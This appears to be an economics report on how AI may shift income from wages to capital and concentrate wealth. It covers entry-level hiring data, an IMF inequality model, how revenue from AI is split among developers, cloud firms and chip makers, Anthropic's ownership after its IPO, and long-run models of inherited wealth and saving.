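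Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers have mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them, and the declines are in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at applying written knowledge, which is most of what new graduates have to offer, but worse at reproducing what people learn through practice.

The researchers do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education and is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and some of the divergence began before AI was in wide use. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and remote work may have made beginners less attractive to employers. SIEPR notes that once the researchers controlled for such factors, the decline was not noticeable until 2024, when AI was a more plausible cause. Since 2022, unemployment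 has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed workers of all ages and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. A large Danish study found no effect of AI adoption on workers' employment, hours or earnings.

New companies may show where hiring is heading. Financial Express' *A brutal 11% plunge* describes a working paper by Hyunjin Kim and Rembrand Koning, who studied nearly 2,900 start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator. Entry-level staff make up 19% of the workforce at start-ups built around AI, compared with 30% at other start-ups, but the difference falls to about four percentage points after adjusting for industry and age. If AI makes it easier to start companies, the extra companies could also make up for the lost junior jobs.

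In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, a 2026 article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Davis found no overall relationship between AI exposure and wage growth across 205 American occupations, but the relationship varied with how much an occupation rewards experience. In occupations where experienced workers earn no more than beginners, greater exposure was associated with wage growth about 0.28 percentage points lower. In occupations that reward experience most, it was associated with wage growth about 0.2 points higher. Lawyers and credit analysts get large rewards for experience, and fast-food cooks get small ones. This is evidence against the idea that AI lowers pay at the top first.

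Measures of wage inequality can leave out the harm to beginners who don't get hired, because they usually cover only people with jobs. If a firm employs a senior worker on $100,000 and a junior on $40,000, AI could narrow the gap by making the junior productive enough to earn $60,000. But if the firm stops hiring juniors instead, the pay gap among its employees disappears, while the person it would have hired earns nothing there.

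### The IMF model: wages and wealth move in opposite directions

Rockall and colleagues model pay and capital income together. They adapt the model of Moll and colleagues, in which automation raises the return on wealth, and fit it to UK survey data from 2016 to 2020 on the jobs, incomes and assets of 28,588 employees. They rank occupations by how much of the work AI could do, and count the highest-ranked ones, which make up 30% of hours worked, as exposed.

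Each percentile of the income distribution is treated as a separate sector. Machines do a share α of the sector's tasks and people do the rest, so:

**wage = (1 − α) × (sector's weight in the economy ÷ its number of workers) × total output**

Suppose AI raises α, the automated share of tasks, from 40% to 50% in a highly paid sector, and total output grows by 10.6%. People's share of the tasks falls from 60% to 50%, so the sector's wage changes by a factor of 50/60 × 1.106, a fall of about 8%. In a sector where α stays the same, the wage rises by 10.6%. The pay gap narrows because highly paid workers are more exposed to AI.

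Households in the model have a 4.5% chance each year of losing all their assets, which stands in for the many things that stop fortunes growing forever. This risk keeps the return on capital higher after automation. Only a tenth of households can invest in productive capital, and the richest hold most of it.

No one knows how much AI will raise the capital share. Rockall and colleagues assume in their main scenario that it rises by 5.5 percentage points between 2014 and 2048, as much as they attribute to the automation of routine work between 1980 and 2014. They also run a version in which AI makes some workers more valuable, especially higher earners, and one in which firms choose how much AI to adopt.

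| Change | Routine automation, 1980–2014 | AI, main scenario | AI that complements workers | AI, firms choose adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage Gini (percentage points) | +2.05 | −1.73 | −0.22 | −3.91 |
| Wealth Gini (percentage points) | +6.89 | +7.18 | +7.16 | +13.67 |
| Capital share (percentage points) | +5.5 | +5.5 | +5.5 | +10.2 |
| Output | +9.6% | +10.6% | +10.6% | +20.7% |
| Average wage | +0.2% | +0.2% | +0.2% | −0.5% |

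A fall of 1.73 points would take a wage Gini of 0.350 to about 0.333. Wealth inequality rises by a similar amount in the first three columns, even though wage inequality goes in different directions. In the main AI scenario, the highest earners lose pay, but their extra income from capital more than makes up for it.

The last column shows why displacing highly paid workers can make wealth more unequal. Adopting AI costs firms money, and they save the most by replacing these workers, so they automate more than in the main scenario. This lowers wages at the top and raises them at the bottom. The extra automation also almost doubles the rise in the capital share and the wealth Gini.

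The wage result is less secure than the wealth result. It nearly disappears if AI complements highly paid workers. The model also has no unemployment, so it can't account for the loss of entry-level jobs, and its workers can't change occupations, so it leaves out the movement into easier jobs that produces Althoff and Reichardt's result. The wealth result depends on savers demanding a higher return. If they supplied capital at a fixed return, as Albrecht assumes, most of the rise in the wealth Gini would probably disappear, but a larger share of income would still go to owners.

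### The argument that AI will not raise income inequality

*No, AI Will Not Skyrocket Income Inequality*, an April 2026 commentary from ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, argues that eliminating half the jobs held by lawyers, consultants and psychiatrists would reduce inequality, because their services would cost less and fewer people would earn high incomes. It also argues that competition will limit AI companies' profits and that AI will never do the work of plumbers, nurses or undertakers. It attributes income inequality mainly to a few people with enormous incomes, such as basketball stars and hedge fund managers, whose position, it argues, AI won't change.

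The IMF results support the first claim on wages. The more firms automate expensive work, the more the wage Gini falls. But the only capital income ITIF considers is the profits of a few AI companies. In the IMF model, producers are perfectly competitive and no AI company earns monopoly profits, but the capital share and the wealth Gini still rise because owners of ordinary capital earn more. Competition between AI companies would not prevent these increases.

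ITIF's point about enormous winners also weakens its own argument. If doctors' and lawyers' salaries are not what makes incomes so unequal, cutting them will not reduce inequality much. Zidar and Zwick found that few of the very richest Americans live mainly on wages and salaries.

ITIF has a stronger case when it doubts that inequality will "skyrocket" while people still do much of the work. If ownership and pay are divided as in the earlier illustration, the IMF's main scenario would add only about three percentage points to the top tenth's share of income over 34 years, even if pay gaps did not narrow. A much larger rise would require AI to do most jobs. ITIF lists jobs that it thinks robots will never do, but does not explain what would stop robots from doing them.

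### How much narrower pay gaps can offset

The income-share identity shows how long narrower pay gaps could hold down income inequality. The table keeps the top tenth's share of capital income at 90% and varies capital's share of total income and the top tenth's share of pay. In the last column, the top tenth receives a tenth of all pay, as it would if everyone earned the same.

| Capital share | Top tenth gets 35% of pay | Top tenth gets 25% of pay | Top tenth gets 10% of pay |
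|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 57% of all income | 51% | 42% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 57.5% | 50% |
| 70% | 73.5% | 70.5% | 66% |
| 90% | 84.5% | 83.5% | 82% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Suppose AI cuts the top tenth's share of pay from 35% to 25%, a very large change. If the capital share stayed at 40%, the top tenth's share of all income would fall by six points. A rise in the capital share to about 49% would cancel that fall. If the capital share rose above about 59%, even perfectly equal pay would leave the top tenth with a larger share of all income than it started with.

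How long this takes depends on the speed of automation. At the pace of the IMF scenario in which firms choose how much AI to adopt, the capital share would rise by those nine points in about 30 years, so incomes could be more equal than today for a generation. Under full automation, with capital growing quickly, the same rise could take only a few years. Pay gaps also have less effect on income inequality as the capital share rises. Cutting the top tenth's share of pay by one point lowers its share of income by 0.6 points when workers receive 60% of national income, but by only 0.1 points when they receive 10%.

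Narrower pay gaps could have a lasting effect if lower-paid workers saved enough of their gains to own a larger share of the capital stock before their wages stopped mattering. That would lower the 90% figure, which the table holds fixed. The IMF scenarios give little reason to expect this by itself, because in them wealth becomes more concentrated even when the lowest-paid workers get the largest raises.

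## Which companies and investors collect the income from AI

The models in the last two sections mostly treat the owners of capital as one group. In practice, AI developers, cloud companies, chip makers and electricity suppliers share the income from AI. Customers also benefit when they pay less than the service is worth to them. How these groups divide the money determines how much goes to AI developers and how much to people who already own shares in large companies.

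### Where a dollar spent on AI goes

Anthropic published its accounts before its stock-market listing in November 2026, so its customers' money is the easiest to follow. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $17 billion and spent $9.9 billion, or 58% of that, on computing and infrastructure, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Most of this spending was rent for other companies' chips and data centres. Another 15% of revenue was adjusted operating profit, which doesn't count pay in shares and some charitable donations as expenses. The remaining 27% or so covered salaries, fees to sales partners and everything else.

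Under ordinary accounting rules, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million. It attributed the loss mainly to renting $5 billion of computing capacity on short contracts, which cost much more than multi-year ones. Customers wanted more of its AI than it had the chips to supply. Hardware was the scarce input, at least in that quarter, so its owners could charge high prices.

Cloud companies also earn money by reselling AI models. About 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through Amazon and Google, which kept about 16% of that revenue, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). When a business buys Claude through Amazon, Amazon may therefore earn money both from its share of the sale and from the computing power it rents to Anthropic.

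The 58 cents covers both answering customers' requests and developing new models, so Sacra, a research firm, cautions against using these figures to calculate gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers). Anthropic's gross margin was minus 94% in 2024, and in 2025 the company projected that it could reach 77% by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap*. A developer could reach a margin like that and still make little profit if it had to spend the money on the next model to keep its customers.

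OpenAI paid out even more of its income in 2025. It had $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs, close to half of which went to Microsoft, according to leaked accounts summarised in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI therefore paid Microsoft more than it received from all its customers, and investors covered the difference.

Cloud companies pass on much of what they receive to chip makers. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, kept about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs in its financial year to January 2025. It earns most of that margin because few rivals can match its design, so the margin could shrink if the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves become good substitutes.

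Electricity accounts for a much smaller share of the spending. By early 2026 Anthropic had promised its suppliers more than $417 billion for 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity, Reuters reports, or about $119 billion per gigawatt. A gigawatt running continuously for ten years uses 88 terawatt-hours. At $80 per megawatt-hour, roughly what American factories pay, that electricity costs $7 billion, or about 6% of the $119 billion.

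Anthropic's commitments have since grown to $895.4 billion. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and the company expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements without fixed amounts, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. Hardware owners have a contractual claim on this money even if the price of AI falls. Anthropic's shareholders get what is left, which could be a very large amount or nothing.

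### Why software's share could rise and then fall

Growiec and colleagues expect hardware owners to do even better in the long run. Because physical capital (K) and thinking (S) are complements in their model, the two divide income as follows:

**income from thinking ÷ income from physical capital = (1 − α)/α × (S ÷ K)^θ, where θ is below zero**

Here α sets the weight of physical capital. Because θ is negative, the ratio falls when thinking becomes more plentiful relative to machines. AI makes thinking plentiful very quickly, because a company that has trained a program can copy it onto every suitable chip at once, whereas building another robot takes metal, energy and factory time. Once every available machine is running a copy, one more copy adds nothing.

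The table shows an illustrative case in which the elasticity of substitution between thinking and machines is 0.5 (θ = −1), physical capital is fixed in quantity and initially earns 40% of income, and AI substitutes perfectly for human thinking.

| AI thinking per unit of human thinking | Workers' share | AI software's share | Physical capital's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| 1 | 21.4% | 21.4% | 57.1% |
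| 2 | 11.1% | 22.2% | 66.7% |
| 9 | 1.3% | 11.7% | 87.0% |
| 99 | under 0.1% | 1.5% | 98.5% |

At first, AI software gains income from workers faster than it loses income to hardware. Its share of income peaks at about 22.5% in this example, then shrinks as thinking becomes so abundant that each unit is worth very little. Growiec and colleagues think the size of the peak depends on how much existing equipment AI can operate. If AI can drive ordinary tractors and run ordinary machine tools, software can spread further before it runs out of machines to operate.

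The owners of AI software do best during the transition in all three of the paper's scenarios. Growiec and colleagues expect inequality to overshoot during this transition, which follows full automation, because even fewer people own AI software than own other capital.

The long-run result depends partly on the assumption that thinking keeps growing faster than physical capital. Elsewhere in the paper, Growiec and colleagues assume that the two grow at the same rate in the long run. If that were exactly true after full automation, S ÷ K would stop changing, and software would keep a constant share of income. Software's share falls to zero only if AI programs keep improving faster than factories can add chips and robots.

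The other assumption is that each input earns roughly what it contributes, and the paper leaves open what happens under monopoly power. A company with the only program that could run a robot well would have no reason to make so many copies that each became nearly worthless. It could charge the robot's owner up to the amount by which the robot earns more with this program than with the next best one. So the income of AI developers depends on how good the next best program is and how soon it arrives.

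### How much innovators usually keep

In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that nearly all the rest went to customers through lower prices. In his estimate, innovators' profits start at around 7% of an innovation's value and fall by about 20% a year as rivals catch up. If the innovation stays useful forever and future income is discounted at 9% a year, innovators keep 0.07 × 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.20), or about 2.2%, of its value.

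This share is an average over a whole economy, and some innovators have kept far more. It is also measured against the total value to society, most of which never appears in national income. If a free program saves someone an hour, they are better off, but nobody's profit rises. Developers could therefore keep a tiny fraction of the value AI creates and still receive a large part of the profits.

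The rapid fall in AI prices suggests that customers are getting most of the value. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, citing research by Mozilla, reports that output as good as that of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, cost about $20 per million tokens (fragments of text) three years ago and costs about $0.40 now. Mozilla attributes much of this fall to open-weight models, which anyone can download. After the American company Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek released strong open-weight models in 2024, competitors had to cut their prices.

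### How closely open-weight models follow

In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first closed model on public sale that scored at least as well on a fixed index of benchmarks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, matched a Claude model that Anthropic had released 64 days earlier, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. By 3 December it was 93 days behind. Other leading open-weight models were 71 to 175 days behind when they were released.

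Most other estimates are longer. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The UK's AI Security Institute puts it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The estimate from private tests is probably the better one, because developers can train on questions that resemble public tests.

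A developer can earn little from any one ability if open-weight models catch up quickly. Suppose it captures half the ability's value until an open-weight model matches it, and nothing afterwards. At a discount rate of 9%, it would keep about 1% of the ability's present value with a three-month lead and under 4% with a ten-month lead. These shares are close to Nordhaus's average, even though the assumed starting share of half is far higher than his 7%.

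Free models also push income towards hardware. Almost any cloud company can offer an open-weight model, so they compete mainly on price. DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for one of its models while another company sold the same model for $0.18, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. But cloud companies still need chips to run these models. The recommended set-up for Kimi K3, released in July, uses at least 64 AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, so few of the people who download it for free can run it.

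However, customers have shifted their usage to open-weight models faster than their spending. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 were open-weight. A year earlier, closed models received 96% of customers' spending there, even though open models were already popular. Customers seem to use cheap models for large volumes of simple work and pay more for difficult work. In one set of tests, the average cost per task was $0.04 with DeepSeek's best model and $2.75 with Anthropic's Fable, according to Hindustan Times.

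### Why developers might keep more

Developers can keep earning high profits if they produce new abilities before the old ones become cheap. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, argues that open models are always catching up because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. How much this helps the leading developers depends on how fast AI improves. If the total value of AI in use grew twelvefold every year, close to half of it would be less than three months old, and only the leading developers could supply that part. If the value grew by 30% a year, about 6% would be that new. A lead of a few months is therefore worth a great deal while progress is fast but very little once it slows. This supports the prediction that software income will rise and then fall, though for a different reason from the one in the Growiec model.

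Scale also protects the leading developers. Few companies can raise the hundreds of billions of dollars that Anthropic has promised its suppliers, and a model costs the same to train whether it has a thousand customers or a billion. But developers that need this much hardware pay much of their income to its owners.

Secrecy could matter more in future. Closed developers see how customers use their models and can train on the feedback, an advantage that open-weight models mostly lack. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes this as the clearest technical area in which closed companies could pull ahead. Companies could also stop releasing free models. Meta used to publish its models but has kept its newer Muse Spark closed, and Moonshot tightened its licence between Kimi K2 and K3, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which summarises an analysis by the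 research firm RedMonk. Companies that give away expensive models need another source of money, such as a cloud business or a government.

The largest uncertainty is whether AI will speed up AI research enough to give one developer a lead that others cannot close. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reads speeding up research in this way as Anthropic's central plan and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). If every leading developer speeds up at the same rate, they will still compete and prices will still fall. Open-weight models might then be fewer months behind, but the gap in ability could be much larger because each month would bring more progress.

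A developer with a lasting lead could keep its best model to itself and use it to compete with its own customers in law, software or drug design, collecting their profits instead of a fee. The economist and blogger Noah Smith expects something like this. He bought Anthropic shares partly because he thinks the company could become a large conglomerate, as he explains in *AI people are very, very, very, very rich* (2026). For now, Anthropic's big customers have some bargaining power. Five of them provided 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*.

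The division between software and hardware also matters less for companies that own both. Google trains models, designs chips and runs data centres, so it collects income whichever is scarce. SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI and also rents chips to Anthropic, as Anthropic (2026) disclosed in its May funding announcement.

### Who owns Anthropic

Two classes of Anthropic shares carry a right to its profits. Class A shares have votes, while Class N shares, which mostly belong to business partners, do not. Three other classes give control but no economic rights, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October.

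After the listing, each of the seven co-founders held about 3.2% of Class A, or roughly 240 million shares, according to Financial Express. Class A makes up a little over half of the shares with economic rights, so each founder owns about 1.8% of the total, and the seven together own about 13%. News reports sometimes mistakenly present the 3.2% as a share of the whole company.

Amazon owns 14.7% of all Anthropic shares and Google owns 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon also holds convertible notes, which are loans it can exchange for shares. Converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.8%, but Amazon has kept a cap on its ownership that prevents this for now.

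Anthropic sold shares at $83 each in its IPO, and they closed at $97.17 on 19 November, their first day of trading, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. Reports of the company's value that week ranged from $1.175 trillion to more than $2 trillion, mostly because they counted the shares differently. About 13.1 billion shares exist, but the fully diluted count is about 18 billion because it includes shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, mainly to staff with options and to Amazon.

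| Price | Value of the 13.1 billion existing shares | Value of about 18 billion fully diluted shares |
|---|---|---|
| $83 (offer price) | $1.09 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| $97.17 (first close) | $1.27 trillion | $1.75 trillion |
| About $90 (second day) | $1.18 trillion | $1.6 trillion |

Smith writes that Anthropic listed at $1.5 trillion and fell to $1.175 trillion the next day, but the first figure uses the diluted share count and the second uses only existing shares. The share price fell about 8% that day and was still above the $83 that the first investors had paid.

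The diluted count gives a better picture of who will receive Anthropic's profits, because staff will almost certainly use options that cost them an average of $2.91 a share. On that basis the approximate division is as follows:

| Owner | Share of Anthropic, fully diluted |
|---|---|
| Amazon, with all its notes converted | 19% |
| Google | 10% |
| Seven co-founders | 9% |
| Staff options and share awards | 16% |
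| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% |
| Venture firms, asset managers, sovereign wealth funds, buyers in the listing and others | 41% |

The staff's 16% covers about 1.8 billion options and 1.1 billion other awards. Together with the founders' shares, these make up nearly all of the $433 billion that Steven Rattner calculated at the first day's closing price. The fortunes vary greatly with seniority. Fore (2026) reports in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A.* that the average non-founder employee had about $44 million at the offer price, and that 598 of them had at least $100 million. Fore also reports that the total fell to about $350 billion when the share price dropped to $88, but the same holdings would be worth about $390 billion at that price. These are paper fortunes that don't account for the taxes staff will owe or the founders' plans to give away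 most of their shares.

Founders and staff own about a quarter of Anthropic and its Public Benefit Fund owns another 5%, so outside investors get about 70 cents of each extra dollar of the company's value. Many of these investors were wealthy before AI. The asset manager ICONIQ Capital held a stake worth about $17 billion and the venture firm Menlo Ventures held one worth more than $14 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. Sovereign wealth funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi also invested, as Beatrice Nolan reports in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026). Income from their stakes belongs to governments, which may or may not spend it on their citizens.

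Amazon shows how much an existing company can gain from AI. It began investing in Anthropic in 2023 and had put in about $8 billion by early 2026. By April the stake was worth about $74 billion on paper. Amazon then invested more, and at the closing price on Anthropic's first day of trading, its shares and notes would be worth about $338 billion if it could convert them all. Anthropic has also agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years. Amazon's shareholders therefore gain from the stake if AI software stays profitable, and from Anthropic's spending on chips and cloud services if the profits move to hardware.

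### Who owns the other developers

OpenAI has a similar mixture of owners. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion and held 27% in October 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. When OpenAI reorganised that month, its non-profit foundation held about 26%, and staff and other investors held the remaining 47%. New share issues will have diluted those stakes since. OpenAI has not yet listed, but it is aiming for a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Smith.

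SpaceX, whose largest shareholder is Elon Musk, absorbed xAI in February 2026 and listed in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also owns a stake in SpaceX. In early 2025 it reported an $8 billion gain, which Bloomberg attributed to that stake. Alphabet's shareholders therefore own parts of Google, Anthropic and xAI, which are competing AI developers.

Google and Meta fund their AI from their advertising businesses. Both have been listed for years, so anyone with a broad share fund already owns a little of each. Alphabet, Google's parent company, was worth $3.49 trillion in mid-November. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, owns about an eighth of the company, a much larger stake than any Anthropic founder has in Anthropic. Success in AI would make both companies' shareholders richer, but it would not create many new fortunes except among their best-paid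 researchers.

Ownership in China can follow the same pattern, as it does at Moonshot, the maker of Kimi. The internet company Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it had bought about 36% of Moonshot for roughly $800 million, though later funding rounds have probably reduced its share. The Chinese government also supports Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai through an $8 billion fund, among other means, according to @IT. Mowshowitz notes in *On Kimi K3* that Moonshot told investors in July 2026 that it planned to list in Hong Kong within six months. Its prospectus may therefore soon give exact stakes.

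Anthropic, SpaceX and OpenAI would have a combined value of about $4.3 trillion at Anthropic's first closing price, SpaceX's listing price and OpenAI's target, compared with $6.3 trillion for Alphabet and Amazon. Even if AI made the newer companies many times more valuable, a large part of the gain would go to people and institutions that were rich before they invested. Founders and early staff have the clearest new fortunes. They own about a quarter of Anthropic but, as far as the published figures show, much less of Google.

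## Why the distribution at the time of automation could last

The founders and early staff of AI developers became rich within a few years because few others could do their work and they were paid partly in shares. Few people are that lucky, but many can still improve their position by earning more, saving from their pay or starting a business. Once income comes mainly from capital, people's wealth will depend on how much they already own, how much of the return they save and how well they invest it. Those who own the most when work is automated could then keep or extend their lead for generations.

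### How different saving rates pull fortunes apart

Without wages, a family's wealth grows at a rate equal to its return multiplied by the fraction of its income that it saves. Suppose two families each start with $1 million and earn 20% a year. One saves 90% of its income and the other saves 50%, so their wealth grows by 18% and 10% a year. After 30 years the first family has $143 million and the second has $17 million. If nobody else owned anything, the first family's share of all wealth would have risen from 50% to 89%, although the second family would still have 17 times its starting wealth.

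The same habits matter more when returns are high. At 5% a year, the gap after 30 years would be only 1.8-fold. If accumulation eventually pushed returns down to the 3% to 5% that Albrecht thinks savers demand, fortunes would diverge at roughly this slower pace. They might keep diverging even then, because the most patient families would keep adding capital at returns too low for anyone else to do so.

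According to Trammell and Patel, inequality would stop growing after full automation only if everyone faced the same tax rate, avoided large losses, saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return. The income Gini would then settle at perhaps 0.95. They expect it to keep rising instead, because they expect saving rates and returns to differ. Piketty thinks the rich save more because they need to spend less of their income on necessities. Trammell and Patel doubt this explanation, since saving rates keep rising all the way up the income scale. But their argument hardly depends on the cause, because whoever keeps saving more than others will eventually be among the richest.

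### Why larger fortunes may earn higher returns

Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth*, studied 12 years of tax records covering the whole population of Norway. Average returns on net worth differed widely between people, with a standard deviation of 22.1%, and wealthier people earned higher returns. Risk-taking does not fully explain the differences, since returns varied even among people who held the same narrow type of asset. People with high returns tended to keep earning them, which Fagereng and colleagues attribute partly to risk and the size of people's holdings, and partly to financial knowledge and talent for business. Parents' returns were also correlated with their children's.

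AI could reduce the part of the gap in returns that comes from knowledge, since everyone might have a good AI adviser, but it would not remove the advantages of investing larger sums. The table shows how much a gap in returns adds to the effect of a gap in saving, for families that each start with $1 million.

| Return | Income saved | Growth of wealth each year | Wealth after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
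| 15% | 50% | 7.5% | $9 million |
| 20% | 50% | 10% | $17 million |
| 20% | 90% | 18% | $143 million |
| 25% | 90% | 22.5% | $441 million |

Trammell and Patel expect unequal returns mainly because small investors cannot buy into many fast-growing companies until late. In the United States, private firms held 8% of corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. Much of a young technology company's value lies in ideas that outsiders find hard to judge and that the company doesn't want to publish. Large investors can pay experts to examine the company, so they will offer more for its shares than the public would. Companies accept the costs of a stock-market listing to raise money from more people, which would matter less if a few people owned nearly everything. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that AI could help small investors by making such companies easier to value or small savings cheaper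 to pool.

Anthropic's listing gives some support to both sides. Hughes reports in *Anthropic's IPO attracts $120 billion in retail demand, surpassing SpaceX* that small investors asked for $115 billion to $120 billion of shares and received about 15% of the shares on offer. More than 360,000 people applied through the brokers Robinhood and Trade PMR, and all of them got at least one share. If the 15% applies to the whole $93.5 billion offering, small investors bought roughly $14 billion, or about 1% of the company. They paid the offer price, many times what staff pay to exercise their options. Most of the growth in the company's value so far had gone to people who owned shares before the listing, though Amazon and Alphabet shareholders had a small part of it.

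*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) tests how far unequal returns alone can concentrate wealth. The simulated households differ in the returns they earn, with a standard deviation of five percentage points, and about 92% of a household's advantage carries over from one year to the next. Without redistribution, the wealth Gini settles at about 0.63 and the top 1% own 24% of wealth, which is less concentrated than in the United States today. Two things stop a few households from collecting everything. Workers keep buying shares out of their wages, and newcomers with little wealth replace some of the households that die each year. Full automation would end the share purchases because workers would no longer earn wages, and longer lives would slow the replacement of households.

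### The end of self-made fortunes

Start-ups increase inequality within a generation, because their founders and early employees receive much of the gain. But they also limit how much inequality passes from one generation to the next, because some of the largest new fortunes go to people who did not inherit one. Trammell and Patel think this turnover will end when the entrepreneurs are AI programs that somebody owns, because the investors who pay for the programs will collect the founders' share as well as their own.

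Rudolf Laine, who writes the blog No Set Gauge, gives two reasons why money has not reliably bought talent so far. Rich people find it hard to recognise talent they lack, and the most talented people often care about things other than pay. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before SpaceX began and gave it far more money for most of its history, but SpaceX easily overtook it. AI removes this difficulty because an investor can copy a program that has performed well. Instead of looking for one gifted founder, a venture fund could run hundreds of AI-led start-ups at once.

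Laine's conclusion differs a little from that of Trammell and Patel, who expect the distribution to keep widening. The blogger Scott Alexander, in his Astral Codex Ten reply to Laine, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, summarises Laine's argument as saying that everyone will have about equally good AI advisers, so everyone will earn about the same return and the distribution will freeze. Laine worries mostly about mobility. Even with a generous income for everyone, people's standing would depend on what their families owned before AI, and nobody could change it much by their own efforts.

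The freeze would come only after AI could do a founder's whole job. Until then, Laine thinks AI makes it easier to start a company, because a small team can do more without hiring. So the years just before full automation could bring unusually high turnover, followed by almost none.

### Inheritance without wages

Most saving today follows a cycle in which young people save from their wages, spend some of the money in retirement and leave the rest behind. Their savings also pay for equipment that raises the next generation's wages. Without wages, the young would have nothing to save. Trammell and Patel expect each child's wealth would then depend on the parents' wealth per child and the proportion they pass on, while knowledge, upbringing and inherited ability would matter less and less.

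Reckless heirs have often spent down family fortunes. In an automated economy, this would be one of the few ways for a fortune to end, and the family could never earn the money back. Trammell and Patel therefore expect wealthy people to put more money into trusts that stop their descendants from spending it. They also expect charitable foundations to grow. American law makes foundations spend at least 5% of their assets a year, but a foundation that earned 20% and spent 5% would still grow by about 15% a year, faster than a family that earned the same return and spent half of it.

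Gaps would open between the old and the young even if nobody inherited anything. Alexander imagines that the government pays everyone $50,000 a year and some people save half of it. At a 20% return, someone who did this for 30 years would have about $30 million, while a new adult would have only the grant. If people lived for centuries, those alive at the time of automation would be far richer than everyone born later.

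### Christiano's model of lasting influence

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described the same possibility in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014), more than a decade before these essays. He starts with a model that he says is plainly wrong about the past. Each year's resources produce the next year's, and whoever controls them at the start controls what they produce. Owners who care mostly about the future reinvest everything, and the rest gradually lose their share. Once only patient owners remain, the distribution stops changing, so someone who gained 1% of the world's resources could expect to keep 1% for a very long time.

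He argues that the model fails today mainly because people are the most valuable resource and nobody can own the next generation of people. He gives four reasons for the failure and explains how machine intelligence could reverse each one.

| Why control fades now | What could change |
|---|---|
| People cannot reliably pass on their values, and their own values drift | Owners could probably give machines the values they want |
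| Someone with 1% of the world's capital receives only about 0.3% of world income, because most income is wages | The same owner would have about 1% of the machine workers too, and so about 1% of all income |
| Governments tax or seize large fortunes | Machines might gain political representation and oppose redistribution |
| Owners die, and the managers who follow them want slightly different things | A machine manager could share the owner's values exactly and never need a successor |

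If machines do all the work, the change in income follows from simple arithmetic. The case for the political change is the weakest of the four, because it assumes governments would give machines something like a vote. Otherwise, human voters could still tax the owners. Christiano calls his overall argument plausible but very far from certain.

### The investment rule that selects the owners

Trammell and Patel add a result about risk. The Kelly rule is a formula for how much to stake on a risky investment to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, and so its long-run growth rate. Suppose investors can repeat a bet that has a 60% chance of doubling the stake and a 40% chance of losing it. Under the rule, they would stake a fifth of their wealth each time. After 60 wins and 40 losses, they would have 7.5 times their original wealth. A more cautious investor who staked a twentieth each time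 would have 2.4 times. One who staked half would have lost 97%, even though that stake has a higher average gain per round than a fifth.

If everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, then given enough time, nearly everything will almost certainly belong to the people who roughly follow the Kelly rule, which maximizes the long-run growth rate of wealth. Trammell and Patel conclude that the eventual owners will be those who start out richest, save the most, invest closest to the Kelly rule, and can best commit themselves and their heirs to keep saving and investing this way. They advise anyone else who wants a noticeable share to save early and take unusual risks, though these risks will probably bankrupt them.

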